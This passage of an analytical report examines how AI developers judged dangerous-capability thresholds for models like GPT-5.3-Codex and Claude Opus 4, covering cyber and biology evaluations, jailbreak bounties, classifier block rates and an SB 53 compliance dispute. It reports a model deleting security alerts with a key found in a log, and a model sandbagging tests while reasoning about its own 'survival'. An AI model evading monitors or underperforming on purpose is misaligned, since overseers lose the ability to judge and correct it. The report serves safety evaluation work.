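The evidence on consistency is thinner. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test assigned to that skill. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the three-point difference between the two models amounts to about three attempts, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI may also have considered the Cyber Range, where it credited the new model with better consistency over long operations. But if OpenAI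 based its decision on CVE-Bench, it could no longer rule out High capability after only a very small change in the score.

### The test that GPT-5.3-Codex failed

OpenAI also had contrary evidence. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tried GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage attack under realistic constraints. The model solved none of the challenges. On Irregular's three other groups of challenges, it did no better than the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking, but Irregular used different software to run at least that model, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

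According to OpenAI's analysis, a severe attack requires the ability to carry out an operation from start to finish. If CyScenarioBench is a fair test of that ability, a score of zero should have ruled out High. OpenAI reported the score without explaining why it still considered the question open.

CyScenarioBench may be harder than the High threshold requires, in which case a model could fail it and still be dangerous. Irregular's testers also had to restart the model because it often gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, so its score of zero may be partly a failure of elicitation.

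The Cyber Range failures are just as hard to interpret. One of the three unsolved scenarios required the model to evade a network's detection rules, which is close to what attacking a hardened target would involve. In early attempts the model set off too many alerts, then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model failed. A real network might contain a similar loophole, as OpenAI recognised when it called the model's methods realistic.

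OpenAI's caution was therefore defensible, but its finding depended on which tests it treated as necessary. It named three in its argument, and the model passed all three. A company that also named CyScenarioBench could have cleared the model on the same evidence.

OpenAI does rule out thresholds when a model fails the chosen tests. In the same system card, it ruled out High capability for AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex on reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly lower on diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day.

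### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the closest safe test of the dangerous act is to watch novices do related but harmless work in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

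The trial included Claude Opus 4, so it bears directly on the doubt Anthropic had left open. It also included o3, which OpenAI had compared with ChatGPT agent.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group a participant was in.

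Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). The models gave no detectable help on this measure. The other measures were more favourable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

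So few people finished the core sequence that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so assistance may have somewhat lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

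### How many people a conclusive trial would need

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect because the tasks were much harder than expected. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Specialists and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, with predictions of 12% and 27%.

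The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ the rate with it. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, *z*₂ is 0.84. The first term is then 7.84.

Suppose AI models double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The term in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.1146 = 0.1762, and the squared difference is 0.066² = 0.00436. The trial would need about 317 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for a benefit, would bring this down to about 250. The same formula gives very different numbers for other effects:

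| If AI models multiply a 6.6% success rate by | Success rate with AI models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.8% | 99 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 317 |
| 1.4 | 9.2% | about 1,640 |

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly the same as doubling the success rate. A null result was therefore the most likely outcome even if the models had this effect. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the null result is moderately good evidence against an effect that large. It is strong evidence against the jump to 40% that the researchers had planned for.

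Anthropic could use groups of only eight to ten people in its bioweapons-acquisition trial because it graded written plans on a percentage scale and the group averages were 38 points apart. A trial that counts how many people complete a task few can do needs far more participants, and that count is the outcome closest to the actual danger.

A better design could reduce the number of participants needed. Measuring how far each participant gets, rather than only who finishes, would use more of the data. Giving participants more time would let more of them finish, which would make a difference between the groups easier to detect. The 156 hours in this trial are far less than the year a would-be attacker has under Anthropic's threshold.

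Even a much larger trial of this kind would leave part of the threshold untested. The researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the techniques, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project. They may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. Two in five participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

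This trial is still the best available evidence for critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger. Models that beat experts on written questions did not enable many novices to do a virologist's work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. But the trial can't rule out a small effect, which could still matter if very many people have access to the model.

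### Saturated tests, weak elicitation and models that hold back

Developers can replace a saturated test if they start early enough. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hacking challenges Google classes as hard, up from six for the previous generation. Google had expected this and had already worked with an outside company on 13 more realistic challenges, each requiring a full multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, so Google could use the new set to distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one after the old set had stopped being able to.

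OpenAI has had less success in biology. Every model in the GPT-5.3-Codex comparison beat the typical expert on virology troubleshooting, as earlier models had done in 2025. The company has built a newer test from 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online, to guard against models having seen the answers. The model has to find errors that experts wrote into the protocols. But this is still a written test, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt how well written tests predict what novices can do.

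Weak elicitation is harder to notice because the developer sees only a low score. Refusals are the easiest case to correct. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to fully answer 30% of OpenAI's questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can't make the same correction for a model that tries and gives up, or that needs better software around it.

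More computation does not reliably solve the problem either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a report on a later model, describes hacking tests with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computation per answer. The model did considerably worse with Deep Think once the testers accounted for the mode's cost, and showed no sign of higher ability even when given ample computation. Testing only the most expensive setting could have underestimated the model.

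A model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, is a more serious problem, since better prompts may not reveal what it can do. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would reward doing so. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Counting refusals as successes does not correct for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

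Sandbagging can't explain why a model passes a test, so it casts no doubt on the scores that led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It does weaken findings that depend on a model failing a test, including OpenAI's conclusion that the model was below High for self-improvement and any finding that a model given stronger safeguards as a precaution is below the next threshold up. Apollo saw sandbagging on knowledge questions rather than on the self-improvement tests, so the evidence against OpenAI's conclusion is indirect. But Apollo warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage could reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do.

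The concern had grown by October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents for the model, the blogger thezvi wrote that evaluation awareness was much higher than before and that its effect on the results was unclear.

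### Three rules for acting on doubt

Google has a third way of turning inconclusive evidence into a decision, besides Anthropic's duty to rule a threshold out and OpenAI's canary thresholds. For each dangerous level of capability, which it calls a critical capability level, Google sets a lower alert threshold, leaving a "safety buffer" between the two. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, when Google still cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it records this as a separate finding and applies protections accordingly.

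| | Anthropic (2025 policy) | OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the doubt | The company cannot show that the model is well below the threshold | The model passes the canary threshold for every required skill | The model reaches an alert threshold set below the critical level |
| What can settle it | Strong evidence that the model lacks a necessary skill | A failed canary test, or further research | Harder tests and expert analysis |
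| If doubt remains | Must apply the stricter safeguards | Applied the stricter safeguards by choice | Applies protections under a "cannot rule out" finding |
| Main weakness | A safe model may fail to earn clearance | The result depends on which skills get a test | The company can move the alert threshold |

These rules can produce opposite findings from similar evidence. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 older challenges and none of the harder, multi-stage ones, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level for hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios and none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High capability level. The tests and thresholds differ, so the companies could both be right. But Google treated failure on the harder tests as enough to rule out the critical level, while OpenAI did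 not treat it as enough to rule out High.

Google's approach has the advantage of separating an alarm from a finding, so the alarm can go off early and often without committing the company to any view about the model. In hacking, it has gone off for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in turn. Once every new model sets it off, the alarm provides no information, and any conclusion about a model has to come from the follow-up tests.

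Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to change the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company raise the threshold to avoid responding to an alert. The company itself decides which of these it is doing.

### A doubt that Google resolved

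Google has reported one case in which further work removed a doubt about biological and related weapons. In August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that 15 experts tested the model on particular attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process. Their assessment, together with the model's general abilities, put it at the alert threshold. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed to study the model further to determine whether the model had reached the critical level.

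By November, later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, according to Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The doubt had lasted between three and four months, while Google sold the model under precautionary protections. Defenders of conditional approval think the process should work this way.

However, the definition of the critical level had changed in the meantime. In August it meant giving an attacker with few resources significant help that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties. By November it meant giving attackers with low to medium resources help that produces "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considered the new framework better matched to real-world harm. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was below even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on a set of biology questions and showed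 no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Google did not make clear how much of the answer came from new evidence about the model and how much from the new definition.

The clearance did not last for later models either. According to thezvi, Google reported in its assessment summary that it could not rule out several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Which doubts more time could have removed

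The doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex was the easiest to reduce. OpenAI had identified that its Cyber Range lacked active defence and the clutter of a real network, and engineers can add both in software without putting anyone in danger. Irregular could also have repeated CyScenarioBench with better methods for keeping the model working on the task. Google was developing harder challenges before its models outgrew the old ones, so OpenAI could have prepared similar tests without delaying the launch. The complaint that OpenAI released the model before answering a question it could have answered therefore has some merit.

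For Claude Opus 4, an answer would have taken much longer. The laboratory trial began about a month after the model's release, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost nine months after the release, though Google was using preliminary results by November 2025. Anthropic could have supplied the model to such a trial before launch, but an eight-week study, plus preparation and analysis, would still have delayed the launch by several months. A trial large enough to detect a doubling would need about 634 people, and a laboratory that could take 153 at a time would need roughly eight months to test them all.

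New models arrive faster than laboratory trials can produce conclusive results. During the eight weeks of the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers added both partway through. A company that waited for a conclusive result would usually have replaced the model by the time it arrived. The result would still be useful as a baseline for judging the next model, particularly if it showed how scores on written tests relate to success in a laboratory.

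More time would not resolve the doubt about sandbagging unless researchers find better ways to detect it, because a model will get the same misleading score on a repeated test if it behaves the same way. Testing also would not settle where the threshold lies. Anthropic could learn from a large enough trial that a model raises novices' success from one in fifteen to two in fifteen, but the company would still have to decide whether that is "significant" help.

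## Would the safeguards be enough if the model had crossed the threshold?

It makes sense to judge the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold, since that is when the public needs them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that the company's safeguards pass this test. Anthropic's policy requires robustness against persistent misuse, but the company could not quantify that requirement because nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack. It interpreted the requirement as identifying the most likely paths to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them, and acknowledged that a stricter reading could require protection against every path. It therefore makes the fairly narrow claim that universal jailbreaks, which almost anyone could find for earlier models, are now hard to get.

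### Classifiers, monitoring and repair

The main obstacle to misuse is a pair of classifiers. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. They add to the refusal training that ASL-2 already requires. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of prohibited, permissible and in-between uses. A language model then generates example conversations for each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

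Offline monitoring reviews conversations afterwards, using more powerful classifiers that would take too long to run live. It can reveal that someone has found a jailbreak, but it can't stop the model from answering. A bug bounty pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.

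When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the older half reduced the attackers' success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took less than an hour to train and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected some attacks to require an entirely new defence, which could take months.

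Anthropic continues to monitor the vetted customers it exempts from the blocking classifiers. An attacker might still bypass the classifiers by posing as one of these customers or stealing their credentials.

### What ASL-3 leaves out on purpose

Anthropic does not intend the ASL-3 deployment measures to block single facts that anyone can look up, or to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions. An amateur who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months would not get far with a technique that works only occasionally.

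Excluding partial jailbreaks is harder to defend than excluding single facts, because an attacker could use several partial jailbreaks one after another. Anthropic also provisionally excluded attackers who get a good plan from the model in a short session and then carry it out alone. It thought this was less likely than sustained use but said it could not be confident.

The largest gap at launch was that Anthropic aimed its first classifiers only at biological weapons, although CBRN-3 covers more than biology. Anthropic was considering whether to extend them, but ten months later its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) still defined the "uses of concern" for ASL-3 as biological threats. Anthropic's doubt about Claude Opus 4 came mainly from biology tests, so starting there was sensible. But if the model had crossed the threshold in chemistry, the new classifiers would not have been designed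 to detect the relevant misuse.

### Guarding the weights

Classifiers don't help once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, most of them standard at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software.

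One control more specific to AI relies on the size of a large model's weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If, to use invented numbers, the weights took up one terabyte and a thief could take out ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days, giving the security staff time to notice. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary. It expected to reach a point "over time" where stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, so it had not reached that point when it released Opus 4.

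Anthropic leaves state programmes that target it, and groups with comparable resources, out of scope because it reasons the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do. That may be true if these groups used the model themselves, but they could also steal the weights and pass them on to an amateur. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and getting it shut down. But a private sale to a single buyer would be much easier to hide.

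The same reasoning does not apply to insiders with access to the weights, whom ASL-3 also leaves outside its scope. A disgruntled employee has no weapons programme, and could gain as much from the model as any other amateur.

### OpenAI's safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI built its biology safeguards in layers too. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help making weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model rates how dangerous the content is and determines whether the user may see it. The two monitors cover all the product's traffic, including what the agent sends to outside tools. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for suspicious accounts. OpenAI can ban the account holders and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

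OpenAI published results for the first three layers. Recall is the share of relevant content that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Layer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Difficult prompts by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Safe answer to 87.9% |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answer to 96.9% |
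| Biology classifier | Conversations resembling real traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, and borderline cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. That is the 12.1% that get past the model's training multiplied by the 19.6% that then get past at least one of the monitors. But the layers are all language models, so a prompt that gets past one may well get past the next. The two rates also come from tests on different material. A skilled attacker could therefore succeed much more than 2.4% of the time, while an unskilled one would probably succeed less often.

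FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that let it bypass some layers of the safeguards but not all. It considered ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

### How much effort it takes to break the classifiers

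Anthropic has tested its classifiers mainly by paying people to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large attempt, which invited 405 people to get answers to ten dangerous questions from a guarded model, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found one technique that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing.

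Anthropic then opened a test to the public in February 2025, challenging people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four teams succeeded, each after at least 33 hours and on average 50. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, only one of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another came close. The other two combined several individual jailbreaks, the kind that ASL-3 does not aim to stop.

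These results don't transfer directly to Claude Opus 4. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. For a closer comparison, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its first bug bounty. The new classifiers stopped 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak has to do this for all eight.

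| System | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with its question | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, with a stronger second check for suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
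| As above, with the first check reading the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None, in about 1,736 hours |

The first system has the same basic design as the classifiers Anthropic announced for Opus 4. The four universal jailbreaks found against it suggest that a skilled and persistent attacker could have got through at launch with about a week of full-time work.

The last system takes less compute to run and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic, but there is little evidence that it is more secure. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up one or two high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show an improvement. Even at the first system's rate, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. A bug bounty that finds no universal jailbreak also doesn't show that none exists. No one in the bounty found one for the third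 system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What government and independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AISI tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards through four rounds of attack and repair, beginning with an earlier version that protected o3. OpenAI reports that AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, and at launch it still planned to send AISI the updated system for further testing. AISI had access that an attacker would not have, including the monitor's reasoning and the text of OpenAI's rules.

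OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its system card reports no separate findings from CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes prototypes of its safeguards before launch, along with versions of its models that had no safeguards.

Encouragingly, Xander Davies of AISI reported that the expert work needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies (2025) also explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the gain was confined to certain subjects. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Resistance depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not much harder to break. This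 supports the idea behind ASL-3, that a developer can greatly strengthen protection in a narrow field if it tries. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, an amateur can use it without spending the hours needed to find it.

FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026. It ran 1,500 attacks on each, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

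| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI calls this a floor, because an attacker could invent a new attack. Fable 5's result also predates Anthropic's narrowing of its biology classifier in August, so some of the model's robustness in biology may have come from the broader classifier that users complained about. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker who fails with one model can switch to another, so even excellent safeguards at one company reduce the overall danger less if a comparable model elsewhere has weak ones.

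### Why a block rate is not the share of harm removed

In the earlier worked comparison, releasing the model was better than waiting only if the safeguards removed more than 92.5% of the harm. A block rate of 98.3% can't be compared directly with that figure, because a block rate doesn't measure the share of harm removed.

A block rate depends on which questions the testers chose. Anthropic's new classifiers blocked 100% of questions from its own trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6% and 72.3% of two public sets of biology questions. Their creators had left out the most dangerous material, and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in the two sets.

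A high block rate can also overstate protection, because attackers can try again. If a classifier stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A universal jailbreak reduces the block rate to near zero for anyone who has it, even if the average over all attacks hardly changes.

On the other hand, safeguards can reduce harm by more than the block rate. Suppose an amateur needs 20 correct answers and has a 90% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all 20 is only 12%. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32.3% under another.

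Anthropic tested this effect on people. It divided 24 novices with scientific training but no experience in biology into three groups of eight, and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the group with only the internet. The third group had the protected model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The jailbreak got answers out of the model, but this group did only about as well as the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit, though, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may do less damage to a model's abilities.

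### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It connects the test results to the danger by setting out who might attack, by what route, and what would stop them. Anthropic's report on its safeguards considers seven routes:

- using a universal jailbreak that someone has made public;
- finding a new one;
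- buying one on the black market;
- abusing the account of an exempt customer;
- stealing the weights;
- using a copy that someone else has stolen;
- asking harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help.

Anthropic considered the public jailbreak the most important route and the others unlikely. It forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An outsider tracking published jailbreaks could check this forecast, but not the claim of "significant obstacles", which is too vague.

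The forecast of a jailbreak on one day in five to ten amounts to between 36 and 73 days a year, and the attacker in Anthropic's threshold has up to a year. If the harm fell in proportion to the days without a jailbreak, the safeguards would remove 80% to 90% of it on this route, less than the 92.5% in the invented example. Degraded answers would raise that share, while an attacker who saved questions for days with a jailbreak would lower it.

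On those days, the public would depend on monitoring. Anthropic's published safety case gives no detection rate for its offline monitoring. OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement system, which flagged every active tester for human review, and staff then banned their accounts. That is a good result, but the testers were trying to extract as much as they could, and someone who asked a few careful questions a week would be harder to spot.

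### Failures since release

The most serious known failure involves ordinary users. Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later read some of the conversations and judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges, so the account checks worked to some extent, but only after the layers meant to block dangerous answers had let some through. Someone with an accurate answer would still have much to do to make a weapon, and the article doesn't describe anyone who tried.

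Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got dangerous biological information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports a highest success rate of 88%. These results seem to conflict with FAR.AI's, published the same week, because FAR.AI counted only techniques that opened up most of a subject. Under ASL-3, Anthropic accepts that someone may occasionally extract a dangerous answer, but tries to prevent sustained help. Cisco's findings are strong evidence that extraction still happens, but weaker evidence that an amateur could rely on it for weeks.

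Safeguards have also failed outside biology. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reports that people quickly got around the model's restrictions on cyberattacks. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, for purposes such as designing explosive devices. ASL-3 does not cover conventional explosives, but the case shows that violent groups already ask these models for technical help and sometimes get it, at least where the defences are ordinary.

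## Do developers apply every safeguard the stricter level requires, and who checks?

A stricter safeguard level can require more than defences against outside users. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". Within days, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken Californian law by leaving out one of those safeguards.

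OpenAI's framework sets four requirements for a model with High capability in cybersecurity. One concerns misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

| Requirement | What OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A short, general description of how it protects the weights |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Refusal training, monitoring, account enforcement and trusted access |
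| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI did not consider adequate for this purpose |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | Free security tools for selected open-source projects, and work with other developers and testers |

### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI divided risky cybersecurity requests into three groups. Low-risk requests have legitimate or educational uses but could help an attacker. High-risk requests involve activities such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning but do no damage. Harmful actions include stealing data or installing malware on someone else's system. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with the first group, give only the safer part of an answer to the second, and refuse the third.

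The two-stage monitor on ChatGPT agent checks conversations as they happen. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught and 88.8% of the model's responses. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful groups. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to catch more, but acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the discovery of a real attacker.

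OpenAI sends risky requests to a weaker model. It also records strikes against each account and can warn, restrict or ban the user. Under the trusted-access scheme, anyone who logged in got the advanced capabilities by default, before any identity check.

Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor. In one campaign, they found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests and 14 partial ones that worked on at least four. In another, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK's AISI took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite these findings. It argued that anyone who jailbroke the model would still face account monitoring, and that it could repair publicly known jailbreaks quickly.

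OpenAI applied every kind of safeguard it had planned against misuse, though testers could get past some of them. Its security controls may well have been in place too, but readers can't confirm this from the system card. The framework lists practices that OpenAI will require for High models, including independent audits and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, but the card does not go through this list. Its brief description of the controls still refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", apparently because OpenAI reused text from the earlier release.

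### The Midas Project's complaint

The watchdog group was the Midas Project, and its complaint concerned the misalignment requirement. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and violations could cost a company millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

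The disputed clause requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it even while only the company's own staff are using it, and safeguards against malicious customers would not help in that case.

OpenAI replied that the clause applies only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a severe attack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. In the system card, the company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every model classed as High in cybersecurity. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version.

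Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

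OpenAI did not argue that it could skip the requirement because it had only "treated" the model as High. That defence would have undermined precautionary activation, since a company could announce the stricter level and then choose which safeguards to apply. It would also have been awkward for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who, according to Fortune (2026), had posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity, a stronger claim than the system card made.

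### What the framework's wording supports

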